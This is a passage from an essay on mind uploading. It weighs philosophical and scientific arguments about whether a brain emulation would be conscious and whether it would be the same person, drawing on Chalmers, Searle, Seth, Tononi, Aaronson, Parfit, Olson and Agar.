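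A harder objection to answer is what the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, as summarized at Downes.ca, calls the "audience problem". Chalmers needs to persuade people who doubt that a silicon brain is conscious, but they have no reason to trust what a half-silicon brain reports about itself. The same objection applies to the reports of Moravec's patient with the button.

Chalmers would say his argument rests on how strange Joe's condition is, whatever Joe reports, because someone whose mind works perfectly should not be so wrong about himself. The philosopher Ned Block objects that this begs the question. If Joe's reports about his experience are all false, something in him has gone badly wrong, and only a functionalist would insist that he is healthy because his parts send the right signals. Mogensen agrees with Block but expects that someone could repair Chalmers's argument, since Joe's condition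 is bizarre however one describes it.

Mogensen's own, more ambitious objection describes how consciousness could disappear without either fading or stopping at a particular neuron. Similarly, if the owner of a wooden house replaces its boards with plastic one at a time, no single board turns it into a plastic house. Halfway through, there may be no correct answer to whether the house is wooden, but it has not become a house of some third material.

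Suppose that a vivid experience is a particular pattern of activity across a whole brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that the thing with the pattern is a brain. At the halfway point, there is no fact about whether Joe has the original vivid experience, and he definitely has no other experience in its place, so he is not seeing pale pink and calling it red. Once chips have replaced every neuron, he definitely has no experience.

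Mogensen's response in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* works only if experience belongs to the pattern as a whole. If colour depended on one patch of tissue and sound on another, the surgeon could remove colour and leave sound, and the patient would again be conscious and badly mistaken. Mogensen calls his reliance on this assumption the greatest weakness of his response. It is also hard to imagine, from the inside, what it could mean for there to be no fact about whether one is conscious. Still, Mogensen has shown that someone can reject substrate independence without accepting either of the strange outcomes that Chalmers describes.

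Chalmers also assumes that a chip can do everything a neuron does. If it can't, he says, the principle is unaffected, because it applies only to systems that share an organisation. That is a fair defence of the principle, but without such a chip, the principle doesn't support the idea that a person could move into a computer.

### Rooms, storms and walls

Searle agreed that the brain produces the mind, but he denied that it does so by computing. In 1980 he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man uses the rulebook to pass back answers so good that they take him for a native speaker. He has done everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

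In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil replied to Searle's Chinese room argument that the man in the room is only one component, like a computer's processor, and that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and notes. He wrote that he understands English although none of his neurons do. Searle's answer was that the man could memorize the rulebook, work outdoors and still understand nothing.

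The example is less persuasive at a realistic scale. A simple emulation of a human brain needs at least about 3 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. A man doing one calculation a second would need nearly a billion years to work through one second of a Chinese speaker's thought. Nobody has reliable intuitions about what such a system would understand. Chalmers makes a similar point about Block's example, in which the population of China imitates a brain. It seems absurd that this crowd could have a mind, but no more absurd than that a mass of neurons could, and a mass of neurons does.

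Searle also argued that a computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, so there is no reason to expect a simulation of a mind to think. Chalmers replies that some properties, such as being wet, depend on what a thing is made of, while others, such as being a computer, depend only on its organisation, so a simulated computer is a computer. The online discussion *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* gives the simpler example of a simulated calculator, which really does add. The dispute is over whether consciousness is more like wetness or addition, so neither example can settle it.

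Searle later made a deeper objection, that nothing is a computer unless somebody interprets it as one. Voltages are physical, but people decide that a high voltage stands for 1. With enough ingenuity, he thought, someone could interpret the molecules in a wall as running a word processor. The computer scientist Mark Bishop uses a similar idea in an argument he calls "dancing with pixies". If running the right program were enough for consciousness, and nearly anything runs nearly every program under some interpretation, then tiny conscious minds would be everywhere. Bishop rejects this as absurd and concludes that a computer cannot understand anything.

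The wall is not really computing, though. Suppose a program passes through ten states in ten seconds. The wall passes through ten states too, and anyone can label them to match, but only afterwards and only for that one run. A machine that adds two binary digits must give the right answer whichever of the four possible pairs someone enters. Chalmers's definition of functional organisation requires this, because it specifies how each part would respond if the other parts were in different states. An emulation has billions of parts that meet this condition, and a wall has no parts that match them.

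Searle is still partly right, since what a circuit computes can depend on how an observer labels its voltages. A circuit that outputs a high voltage only when both inputs are high computes "and" if high stands for 1, but "or" if low stands for 1. Functionalists can accept this, because they care about the pattern of causes, which relabelling doesn't change.

### Information without a body

The American literary scholar Katherine Hayles asked why anyone came to think that a mind could leave its body. In *How We Became Posthuman* (1999), she begins with Moravec's robot surgeon, which struck her as a nightmare, and traces the idea back to the 1940s. Shannon's measure of information ignored a message's meaning and medium, which suited telephone engineers. At a series of conferences in New York between 1946 and 1953, mathematicians, engineers and biologists applied this measure to animals and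 people. The British physicist Donald MacKay proposed a rival definition of information that included a message's effect on its recipient, but this was much harder to measure, and Shannon's prevailed. By 1950 the mathematician Norbert Wiener was suggesting that it was conceptually possible to send a human being by telegraph.

Hayles's history shows how a convenient choice turned into a belief about the world. Shannon ignored the medium in order to measure messages, and it does not follow that a mind can do without its medium. But explaining where an idea came from does not show that it is wrong. Functionalists also agree with Hayles that information always needs some physical form, though they deny that a mind needs the particular form it has now.

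Raymond Tallis, a British philosopher and former doctor, argues in *Technoimmortalization* that a human being can't be reduced to information, because information exists only when it informs someone. A botanist can work out a tree's age from its rings, but the tree doesn't know its age. A theory that builds conscious minds out of information therefore assumes the minds it is supposed to explain. Tallis adds that information is general and anyone can share it, whereas his experience of writing in a taverna on the island of Samos belongs only to him.

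He is right about information in the everyday sense, and his objection applies to writers who say that a person simply is information. It is weaker against functionalism, because a neuron can make its neighbour fire without a reader to interpret the signal, and a chip can do the same. The gap he describes between private experience and impersonal facts is real, but it lies between experience and any physical description, including a description of living tissue. As Chalmers says, nobody knows how either silicon or neurons could be conscious.

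Tallis also thinks that a mind without a body would have no goals and no world to live in. *Does a Mind Need a Body?* (McKeown and Lawrence, 2021) is a debate on this question between two ethicists, who end up closer together than they began. Alex McKeown argues that a mind must exist in something physical but allows that engineers may create new kinds of body. David Lawrence, arguing the other side, concedes that a mind needs some host and denies only that it needs a specific one. An upload with artificial eyes and limbs, or with a virtual body in a virtual world, would satisfy both ethicists.

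Other critics say that patternism brings back the soul it claims to have left behind. According to The New Atlantis, every defence of uploading uses some word in place of "soul" to mean something that carries a person's identity and can separate from the body. The theologians Burdett and Leung (2023), in *The Machine in the Ghost*, compare uploading to gnosticism, ancient religious movements which taught that divine sparks were trapped in a corrupt material world. In their view, advocates of uploading treat information as the spark and the computer as a kind of heaven. They point out that a philosophy of information need not lead to this conclusion. The philosopher Luciano Floridi writes that "we are our information", but he dismisses the transhumanists, who hope to transcend the human body through technology, as full of "fanciful and fictional claims".

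The idea that a person is a pattern of information resembles the idea of a soul. This resemblance probably explains some of uploading's appeal, and it should make believers check whether they are accepting weak evidence because they like the conclusion. But unlike a soul, a pattern can't exist without matter, doesn't act on the body from outside, and would be gone if every copy were destroyed. Resembling a religious idea also doesn't make a theory false. The physicist Fred Hoyle complained that the Big Bang theory sounded like the book of Genesis, and the theory turned out to be right.

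### Living tissue

Searle called his position biological naturalism. He held that brains cause consciousness much as stomachs cause digestion, and that a machine would need the same causal powers to be conscious. He never identified those powers, but Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, has tried to identify them. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (Seth, 2025) argues that consciousness depends on being a living organism, and that computation alone is probably not enough. Seth's essay on the same theme won a Berggruen Prize for 2025. *Only What Is Alive Can Be Conscious* (Gardels, 2026) summarizes his claim as consciousness being inseparable from life.

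Seth begins with the difference between brains and computers. Engineers go to great lengths to keep a computer's program separate from the machine, whereas a brain's activity changes its tissue and the tissue shapes the activity. Each neuron also has to keep itself alive, and the brain has to keep the body's temperature, blood pressure and blood sugar within narrow limits. Seth thinks feelings such as hunger, fear and pain are how an animal experiences this regulation, and that they are the basis of every other kind of experience.

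This gives Seth a reply to the replacement argument. Alex O'Connor's *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* reports one of Seth's examples, that some neurons respond to the body's metabolism, the chemistry that keeps cells alive. A chip that did everything such a neuron does would have to take part in that chemistry. An emulator could include a simulated metabolism, but Seth thinks this would be like a simulated storm, since a program can calculate how much sugar a cell burns without keeping anything alive.

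It is hard to say what is special about life. Every being known to be conscious is alive, but that doesn't show that consciousness requires life, since until the twentieth century everything that could play chess was alive too. In *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Johannes Kleiner accepts that Seth's view deserves a place in the science of consciousness, but argues that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living things. A robot could regulate its own temperature and energy supply, and perhaps one day repair itself. Life is also not enough for consciousness, since a patient under deep anaesthetic is alive but feels nothing.

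Seth does not rule out conscious machines. He thinks they become more plausible as engineers make them more like brains or more like living things. In an interview with Nautilus, he said that simulating a brain on today's computers would not create a conscious system, but added that he might be wrong.

### The hardware and not the program

The Italian neuroscientist Giulio Tononi started from the features of experience. Any experience is unified, since nobody sees the left half of a scene separately from the right half. Tononi inferred that the parts of a conscious system must affect one another so thoroughly that the whole does more than the parts do separately. His integrated information theory, first published in 2004, measures this integration with a number, Φ (phi).

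If two units, each either on or off, copy each other's last state, cutting the link between them destroys the pattern, and Φ is above zero. If each unit copies only its own last state, the cut changes nothing, and Φ is zero. Calculating Φ for a larger system means comparing every way of dividing its parts and using the division that does the least damage. This takes so much computing that nobody can calculate Φ exactly for a brain.

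The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, contains about four fifths of the brain's neurons, yet people with severe damage to it, and even a few born without one, are conscious. Integrated information theory can explain this because the cerebellum's circuits work side by side and have little effect on one another, so their Φ should be low.

The theory counts against uploading a mind to an ordinary computer. In such a machine, each transistor affects only a few others, and most signals pass through narrow channels. According to the theory, the machine divides into many tiny units with almost no Φ, whatever program it runs, including a brain emulation. In 2024 Graham Findlay and colleagues, including Tononi, analysed a small network of on–off units and a simple computer programmed to simulate it. The computer reproduced the network's behaviour exactly but lacked its integrated structure. Tononi's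 followers accept that a silicon machine could be conscious if its physical connections were like a brain's, but they deny that a program can make up for wiring that lacks this structure.

Chalmers imagines replacing each neuron in a brain with its own chip, or with a tiny person doing its job. The workers then take over one another's tasks until one worker does them all, using written records of each neuron's state. He thinks consciousness survives, because the records still affect one another in the right way through the worker. Followers of integrated information theory think it disappears, because a record has no effect on anything while it waits to be read. The two sides could therefore agree that a brain made of silicon neurons is conscious, but disagree about whether the same brain would be conscious running as software in a data centre.

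Integrated information theory has serious problems. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a large enough grid of simple logic gates would have a higher Φ than a human brain, though it did nothing intelligent. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious, which many researchers took as a reason to reject the theory. In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed a letter that called it pseudoscience. In 2025 a large collaboration published a test on 256 people, designed jointly by supporters of the theory and of a rival. The results contradicted important predictions of both theories. For instance, the researchers did not find the sustained synchrony at the back of the brain that Tononi's theory predicted. They could not test what his theory implies about computers.

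### Could physics prevent the copy?

Everything so far assumes that a scanner could record whatever matters in a brain. Penrose doubts this because he thinks the brain does something no computer can. He starts from Kurt Gödel's theorem that, for any reliable program that proves statements about arithmetic, there is a true statement the program cannot prove. Penrose argues that human mathematicians can see that such statements are true, so their minds are not programs. He and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff attributed this extra ability to unknown quantum processes in microtubules, which are tubes inside neurons.

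Mathematicians can see that the statement is true only if they know that the program never makes mistakes, and they could not know this about a program as complicated as a brain. People also make mistakes. Aaronson (2013) jokes in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* that Penrose could never consistently affirm the sentence "Penrose will never affirm this statement", though anyone else could.

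The biology is doubtful too. Quantum computing depends on delicate states that break down on contact with warm, moving molecules. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that such states in the brain would last no longer than about a ten-trillionth of a second, while a neuron takes about a thousandth of a second to fire. In 2024 researchers at Wellesley College reported that rats given a drug that binds to microtubules took about a minute longer to lose consciousness under an anaesthetic gas. This suggests that the gas may act on microtubules, but the drug could have caused the delay without any quantum computing.

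Aaronson rejects Penrose's theory but takes seriously the possibility that a brain's exact state cannot be copied. He relies on the no-cloning theorem, which says that no machine can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof is short. The smallest unit of quantum information, a qubit, can be in a mixture of 0 and 1, written

α|0⟩ + β|1⟩

Here α and β determine how likely each result is when someone measures it. Suppose a machine copies 0 and 1 correctly, turning |0⟩ into |00⟩ and |1⟩ into |11⟩. Quantum processes are linear, so the machine must treat each part of a mixture as it would treat that part alone, and it produces

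α|00⟩ + β|11⟩

Two genuine copies would instead be

α²|00⟩ + αβ|01⟩ + αβ|10⟩ + β²|11⟩

These are the same only if α or β is zero. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, the machine's two outputs always match when someone measures them, while two genuine copies would match only half the time.

This matters for brains only if tiny quantum events affect what a person does. Neurons fire when ion channels open, and whether a channel opens can depend on very small disturbances. Aaronson thinks chance events at this scale might grow, over perhaps thirty seconds, until they change a decision. He asks how long this would take, how it would happen, and whether the event would leave other traces that a scanner could read instead. He thinks neuroscientists and physicists could answer these open questions, perhaps within fifty years.

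He has good reason to look to physics because, he writes, people can answer any practical obstacle to copying a brain by saying that future nanorobots will overcome it. If the brain is a kind of computer, science would ordinarily lead us to expect that its program can be copied, and anyone who calls uploading a fantasy should be able to say which fact about the universe makes it one. He is sceptical of his own proposal, which also requires some quantum states to have survived undisturbed since the early universe.

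Kurzweil gave Penrose a simpler answer in 2001. He argued that his quantum state was very different from what it had been a minute before, yet nobody thought he had become someone else. A copy as close to him as he was to himself a minute earlier would therefore be "good enough for any conceivable purpose". This is a strong reply to anyone who demands a perfect copy, since living people do not perfectly match their own earlier states either.

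The kind of difference matters as well as its size. A minute of ordinary life changes a brain but leaves its memories and habits intact, while a copying error of the same size could fall anywhere and damage them. Similarly, a contract may remain valid after someone edits fifty words of it, but probably not after fifty words are changed at random. Kurzweil's standard therefore works only if the scanner's errors are as harmless as the changes of ordinary life.

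Aaronson and Kurzweil also differ in that Aaronson asks whether an outsider could predict someone's choices, while Kurzweil wants a copy that remains much the same person. Aaronson accepts that measurements that left the brain unharmed might be enough to build a digital imitation that fooled the person's closest friends for decades.

Even a mind that depended on quantum states might be possible to copy. Craig Gidney (2016), who works on quantum computing, points out that hidden information can affect behaviour only if something in the brain interacts with it, and someone who ran that brain on their own machine could learn a little of the information each time. The copying would fail if unknown states kept arriving from outside. Quantum teleportation could move such a mind by transferring its unknown state to another place, but this necessarily destroys the original, so no backup would remain.

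### What evidence could settle

Some claims on both sides are wrong. A simulation can share properties with what it simulates, so Searle's example of a simulated storm does not show that uploads would feel nothing. The no-cloning theorem would rule out uploading only if the mind depends on quantum states that nobody has found. A person is also not information in the way that a file is. A complete brain scan does nothing by itself, and even the optimists' argument requires a machine to run it.

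The central premise, that computation is enough for a mind, is open to doubt but not refuted. The replacement argument is still the best reason to accept it, though Mogensen shows that a careful opponent can avoid its conclusion. Experiments can strengthen or weaken some of the rival views. Biologists can measure how much a neuron's signals depend on its metabolism, and researchers can test which theories best predict when people are conscious.

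Such experiments rely on people who can say what they felt, so they cannot settle whether an upload is conscious. Functionalists, biological naturalists and followers of Tononi can agree about consciousness in every living adult and still disagree about an upload, which would say the same things whoever was right. Kurzweil accepts that no objective test of consciousness exists. He expects people to believe that machines are conscious because the machines will be charming, funny and angry when doubted, and calls this "a political prediction, not a philosophical argument". Chalmers likewise expects that people whose friends have had part of their brains replaced will soon stop worrying. Both may be right about what people will believe, but people could believe an upload was conscious even if it felt nothing.

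## Would the upload be you?

Suppose the functionalists are right and an upload would be conscious. For people to escape death by moving into computers, as the optimists promise, the person who lies down for the scan must also be the one who wakes up afterwards. If someone else wakes up, the original person has died.

The difficulty is that "same" has two meanings. Two new coins from one mint are exactly alike, but someone who spends one still has the other. Philosophers call such things qualitatively identical. Something is numerically identical only to itself. A woman of eighty is numerically identical to the girl she was at eight, though they are hardly alike. Chalmers imagines a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same kinds of experience. If someone killed Chalmers, the twin's survival might be some consolation, but Chalmers would still be dead. An upload could therefore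 have all of a person's thoughts and feelings without being that person.

### The argument from duplication

Chalmers sets out one argument against surviving an upload and one in favour. The argument against begins with a harmless scan. BioDave gets up from the scanner, and DigiDave wakes in the computer. Both remember Dave's childhood, and both believe they are Dave. They cannot both be right, because if BioDave is Dave and DigiDave is Dave, then BioDave is DigiDave. But BioDave may have a headache that DigiDave does not feel, and either could die while the other lived. Since BioDave has Dave's body and brain, most people would say that he is Dave and should keep Dave's house. The argument then runs:

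1. When the scan leaves the original alive, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave in that case, he is not Dave when the scan destroys the original.
3. So DigiDave is not Dave when the scan destroys the original.

The step from the harmless scan to the destructive one is plausible because the computer receives the same data and runs the same program in both cases. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci rejects uploading on this ground. He argues that a machine that can copy people without destroying them makes duplicates, and that destroying the original does not turn a duplicate into the original. For the same reason, he thinks the transporter in *Star Trek* kills Captain Kirk.

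Some philosophers answer that a person survives as whichever later being continues them most closely. That is BioDave if he exists, and otherwise DigiDave. This makes Dave's survival depend on events that have no effect on DigiDave. Suppose a technician destroys Dave's sleeping body an hour after DigiDave wakes up. On this theory, DigiDave either becomes Dave at that moment, without noticing any change, or never becomes Dave because the technician waited.

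The stricter rule that nobody survives being copied is worse. In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Eric Olson points out that under this rule, if Martians secretly scanned him and started up a copy while he was speaking, he would cease to exist in mid-sentence. A new person with his body and memories would finish the sentence, and no one would notice.

### The argument from gradual replacement

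Chalmers's argument that the upload would be you uses the same kind of imagined surgery as his argument about consciousness. Each month a surgeon replaces 1 per cent of Dave's brain with a circuit that does the same job, and after 100 months no neurons are left.

1. After each operation, the patient is the same person as before it.
2. If every operation preserves the person, so does the whole series.
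3. So the patient with the silicon brain is Dave.

If replacing 1 per cent of Dave's brain seems enough to kill him, the steps could be smaller, down to a single neuron. It is hard to believe that swapping one neuron could kill someone. Critics can say that survival comes in degrees and that Dave dies little by little. Chalmers replies that the ordinary replacement of matter in the brain might then be slowly killing everyone.

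Chalmers's argument is strongest if Dave stays awake throughout. Replacing one neuron does not interrupt Dave's stream of consciousness, so a single stream runs from the first operation to the last. The physicist Mark Gubrud objects to Moravec's version of the story, in which the patient notices no difference. A bomb could destroy someone's brain faster than nerve signals travel, and the victim would notice nothing either. Gubrud is right that failing to notice one's death is no evidence of survival, but the bomb ends the stream of consciousness, and Chalmers's argument depends on the stream continuing.

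Chalmers then imagines faster versions of the surgery. If Dave survives an operation that takes 100 months, he should survive one that takes hours, then minutes, then seconds. At the limit, the surgeon replaces the whole brain at once, which is destructive uploading. By this reasoning Dave survives, which contradicts the argument from duplication.

One of the arguments must contain a mistake. Chalmers thinks the best reply for optimists is that a person can split in two, and the best reply for pessimists is that the stages between the old brain and the new one are essential to survival. He is unsure whether people could survive destructive uploading but reasonably confident that they could survive gradual uploading.

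### Whether speed matters

In *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy* (2015), Keith Wiley and Randal Koene argue that a person survives both gradual and fast uploading or neither. Replacing a brain at 1,000 neurons a second takes about 1,000 days. If people survive at that speed but not when the replacement is instant, then either replacement becomes fatal at some exact speed or survival fades as the speed rises, and Wiley and Koene find both ideas unacceptable. They make a similar argument about distance. An artificial brain built in another room differs from one built inside the skull only in location, and they consider it absurd that a person could survive a move of up to 93 centimetres but no further.

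Clas Weber, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, replies that speed matters for ordinary objects. A car stays the same car if a garage replaces its parts over many years, but the owner gets a new car if the garage throws away every part at once and assembles the same model from new ones. Weber explains the difference by immanent causation, in which a thing's own earlier states bring about its later ones. When a surgeon replaces 1 per cent of a brain, the other 99 per cent keeps working and largely determines what the brain does next. In scan-and-copy uploading, a scanner and a factory produce the new brain, and the old one affects it only through a file.

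This explains well how speed could matter without any exact speed being fatal, because the share of the brain that carries on falls smoothly as the steps get bigger. But survival would then probably be a matter of degree too, and it is hard to see what that would mean for someone who wants to know whether they will wake up. Chalmers also doubts that examples like the car prove much about people. Whether a rebuilt ship is the old ship may be only a question of how we use words, but whether a patient survives seems to be more than that.

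Gradual replacement does not fully avoid the problem of duplication either. In the seventeenth century Thomas Hobbes imagined someone collecting the planks removed from a ship during repairs and building a second ship from them. Suppose Dave's operation takes an hour, and the surgeon keeps every neuron alive and reassembles the original brain in another body. Two people would again claim to be Dave, and the one with the old neurons would have a strong case. If he is Dave, then Dave's survival as the silicon patient seems to depend on whether the surgeon threw the neurons away.

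### Parfit's answer

On the psychological view, people continue to exist through their memories, intentions and character. On the simplest version, a later person is you if, and only if, they remember being you. In the eighteenth century Thomas Reid showed why this fails. In his example, a general remembers capturing an enemy flag as a young officer. The officer remembered being flogged as a boy, but the general has forgotten the flogging. By the memory test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy.

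In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit avoided this problem by defining psychological continuity as an overlapping chain of strong connections. He counted two people as strongly connected if they share at least half as many direct psychological links, such as memories and intentions, as nearly everyone has from one day to the next. Such a chain joins the general to the boy through the officer. It would also join Dave to DigiDave and to any number of other copies.

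Parfit thought this revealed a mistake about what people should want. He imagined that surgeons divide his brain and transplant each half into the body of a different brother. If only one transplant worked, he would survive, since some people live on after surgeons remove or disconnect half of their brain. If both work, he cannot be both of the resulting people, because they are two different people. But a double success can hardly be as bad as death. He concluded that what matters is relation R (psychological continuity and connectedness, whatever the cause) rather than identity.

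He applied this to a machine that scans his body on Earth, destroys it and builds a replica on Mars. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) quotes his description of the pessimist's view that the replica is "someone else, who has been made to be exactly like me". The paper proposes settling the matter by calculation, comparing someone's mental states a day before and a day after teleportation with states two days apart in someone who stayed at home. The calculation could measure how closely the states are related, but two copies could score equally well, so it could not show that either was the original.

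Parfit thought that being destroyed and replicated was about as good as ordinary survival, so he did not need to settle which was the original. He also said that ordinary survival is about as bad as being destroyed and replicated. His view makes uploading less frightening, but only because it makes everyday life seem less secure. Parfit found the idea liberating, but few people who hope to live for ever would.

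Olson tests Parfit's view by imagining that criminals kidnap him. They will scan him, create a computer person just like him, and then torture either the computer person or the man with his body. They let him choose which. If relation R were all that mattered, a selfish person would not care which one suffered, but Olson would much rather it were the computer person. Most people would probably agree. Olson admits that his reaction could be mistaken, and theirs could be too, since everyone has grown up in a world where caring about your future means caring about your body.

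### Becoming two people

The psychiatrist Michael Cerullo proposes that after a harmless scan, Dave continues as both BioDave and DigiDave. He calls this psychological branching identity. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, has published a defence of the same idea, criticizing the assumption that the original stream of consciousness stays in the old brain while an unrelated stream begins in the computer.

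The view that both copies are Dave treats them fairly, since both remember his life and continue his plans. But if identity has its usual meaning, this view leads back to the contradiction that BioDave is DigiDave. In the 1970s the philosopher David Lewis proposed a way to avoid this. He argued that two people lived Dave's life all along, like two railway lines that share a track until they diverge. The drawback is that the number of people sitting in Dave's chair today then depends on whether someone copies him next year.

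Branching is also unhelpful to a patient who asks what will happen next. If Dave will be both people, he should expect to wake in the hospital and in the computer, but nobody will have both experiences. Courts would need a clearer answer, because two people cannot each own all of Dave's house. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human*, suggest that identity after uploading is partly a social construction. Society could decide who owns the house, but it is less clear that it could decide whether Dave is dead.

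### Can a person travel as information?

Olson thinks the puzzles about copies arise from a simpler problem, which is that people are material things, most probably animals. An animal can replace its matter bit by bit but not all at once, and moving it means moving at least some of that matter, so a dog cannot be sent by telegraph. Scanning an animal may leave it unharmed, injure it or destroy it, but does not put it into a computer. If you are an animal, you were once an embryo, and that will never be true of a computer. The same argument applies if you are a brain.

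Kurzweil would answer that a person is a pattern. Olson notes that this would remove the puzzle about copies, since two computers could hold the same person, just as two books can both contain *Moby-Dick*. But people change, for example by falling asleep or learning French, and patterns do not. If someone rearranges a square of chairs into a circle, the chairs take on a new pattern, but the square pattern does not become round. So a person can at most be a thing that has a pattern.

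Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, similarly argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, like the text of a book, and not a particular thing. The American philosopher Susan Schneider objects that the mind can't be a program, because a program is abstract, like an equation, whereas a mind exists at a particular time and causes things to happen. She and Joseph Corabi also argue that people, like other objects, cannot have gaps in their existence, as an uploaded person would between the scan and the moment the computer starts. Olson agrees with their conclusion but says he cannot follow their argument about gaps.

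The best reply to Olson is that some particular things do travel as information. Two people can begin a chess game on a wooden board and finish it by email, without sending the board or pieces anywhere. The game is still a particular thing, since it takes place at particular times and changes with every move. If people are more like games than like dogs, uploading could move them. But players who continued the same game on two boards wouldn't care which was the original, whereas BioDave would care very much if someone proposed to destroy him because a copy existed.

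Olson also imagines that a British society and an Austrian one both have a brain scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein, the philosopher who died in 1951. The British want to question a replica about his work without reviving him, because they think he has suffered enough. The Austrians want to bring him back to attract tourists. Both load the same data into the same kind of computer, so if uploading is survival, the British have revived Wittgenstein against their own wishes. Parfit could accept that there is no real difference between the two projects. Olson considers this absurd, because an original and a replica are different things.

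### Kurzweil on the copy problem

In his 2001 essay, Kurzweil worried that gradual replacement has the same result as copying him and destroying the original. In his contribution to Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002), he concluded that either procedure would be "the end of me", although friends might not notice. But he also noted that his body replaces its own matter all the time, so he seemed to be constantly turning into someone else, and he left the question open.

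In *This is your brain on neural implants*, he repeats that the body replaces itself within months and adds that people still assume their identity persists. According to the book-summary site Shortform, he goes further and holds that gradual replacement preserves identity because the pattern continues without a break. This fits his prediction that people will merge with machines step by step. It also commits him to something like Weber's view that how an upload is made matters, since copying him and destroying the original could produce the same pattern. He has therefore not answered his own objection that the two procedures have the same result.

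He also exaggerates the biology. Most of the molecules in a neuron are replaced over time, but the cell largely keeps the DNA it had when it formed, and researchers have found proteins in rat brains that last more than a year. Ordinary replacement is slower and less complete than he suggests, and the cell's own machinery carries it out.

### What philosophers think

In late 2020 a survey asked philosophers whether replacing a brain with a digital emulation would be survival or death. PhilPapers' *Survey Results* gives these figures, along with the answers about a teletransporter that rebuilds the body from new matter:

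| Question | Survival | Death | Other | Number answering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mind uploading | 27% | 54% | 19% | 1,016 |
| Teletransporter | 35% | 40% | 26% | 1,575 |

(Respondents could choose more than one answer, so the figures can add up to more than 100 per cent.)

Among philosophers who chose an answer about uploading, twice as many chose "death" as "survival". Philosophers were less pessimistic about the teletransporter. It returns a living human body, which few people would expect to be unconscious, so those who answered "death" in that case were probably thinking about identity. The extra pessimism about uploading may come largely from doubts that an emulation would be conscious, though fewer people answered the uploading question, and it didn't specify whether the replacement was gradual.

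Chalmers reports that in a 2009 survey, 67 per cent of philosophers with a psychological view of identity judged that a person would survive the teletransporter, and 22 per cent judged that the person would die. Among those with a biological view, 12 per cent chose survival and 70 per cent chose death. The disagreement follows from different ideas of what a person is, so more detail about the machine would not resolve it.

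In *The Cryonics Survey of 2022*, 43 per cent of respondents said they cared as much about the person they would be 200 years after a destructive upload as about themselves today. People who answer a survey about freezing the dead are unlikely to represent the public. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* measured moral approval instead. To keep participants from thinking there were two copies of the same mind, it used a story in which nanobots replace a researcher's neurons one by one and his body collapses.

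### Agar's wager

People may have to choose whether to upload before anyone settles the philosophical questions. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, Nicholas Agar (2011) argues that they should refuse. His argument, Searle's Wager, is modelled on Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God and named after the philosopher who denied that programs can think. The person choosing does not know whether Kurzweil or Searle is right.

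| Choice | Kurzweil is right | Searle is right |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keep your brain | You live, with modest enhancements | You live, with modest enhancements |
| Upload and destroy your brain | You live, with far greater powers and no disease | You are dead |

Agar thinks that even someone who is 80 per cent sure of Kurzweil's view should keep their brain. Whether that is right depends on how good the upload's life would be. Count death as zero, and let *R* be the value of the life you would have if you refused, *U* the value of life as an upload, and *p* the chance that you survive. Uploading is the better bet when

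*p* × *U* > *R*, or *U* > *R*/*p*

If *p* is 0.8, life as an upload has to be only 25 per cent better than the alternative to justify the gamble. Kurzweil expects uploads to become millions of times more intelligent than people are now. If that intelligence made life even 30 per cent better, uploading would be worth the risk.

Agar doubts that people would value the extra powers enough to justify the risk of uploading. Most would prefer a one-in-ten chance of $1 million to a one-in-a-thousand chance of $100 million, although both are worth $100,000 on average. Moderate enhancements would already let people live longer, learn languages easily and play better bridge, and few present desires require a mind the size of a planet. A vastly changed mind might also stop caring about the children it once wanted to protect. He expects medicine to extend life greatly before uploading becomes possible,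 so people would have more to lose by uploading.

Neil Levy replies in *Searle's Wager* that a rule against doing anything that might cause death gives no guidance, because too many ordinary actions, such as crossing a road, might. This defeats the simplest version of the wager, but Agar also says the probability of death has to be more than tiny. His better defence is that a 20 per cent risk of death is far greater than the risk of crossing a road.

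Agar's table also omits the outcome in which the upload is conscious but is someone else. If you think the upload has an 80 per cent chance of being conscious, and a conscious upload has a 50 per cent chance of being you, *p* falls to 0.4 and life as an upload has to be two and a half times as good. Doubts about identity therefore strengthen his case. But for everyone concerned, the missing outcome is not as bad as plain death, because someone who loves your family and wants to finish your work would still be there.

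Agar accepts that the terminally ill might reasonably upload, since they have little to lose. The essay *Killed by Bad Philosophy* favors uploading for everyone. It imagines grandchildren in 2110 who conclude that their ancestors died because they could not accept being physical machines. For a patient with two weeks to live, a one-in-a-thousand chance would be worth taking if it led to more than 2,000 equally good weeks, or about 38 years. But that probability has to account for everything that could go wrong, including bad preservation, scientists who never learn to run the scan, and a future in which nobody tries.

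In *From Carbon to Silicon*, Taveira (2025) describes a choice you might face after a car crash. You can have your brain scanned and uploaded to a computer that controls a new body, or have surgeons move your living brain into a new body in a dangerous operation. Taveira argues that people can survive uploading. If both lives would be equally good, you should choose the upload only if you think you are more likely to survive it than the operation. By this reasoning, someone who would accept a 90 per cent risk of dying in surgery to avoid the upload must think their chance of surviving the upload is below 10 per cent.

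Agar's table and the formula both treat death as the worst result. Being uploaded could turn out worse than dying, since whoever controls the computer could copy the upload, force it to work or torture it, as Olson's kidnappers do. If that is a serious possibility, *U* could be below zero, and even a dying patient would have a reason to refuse uploading.

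## How accurate have predictions of this kind been?

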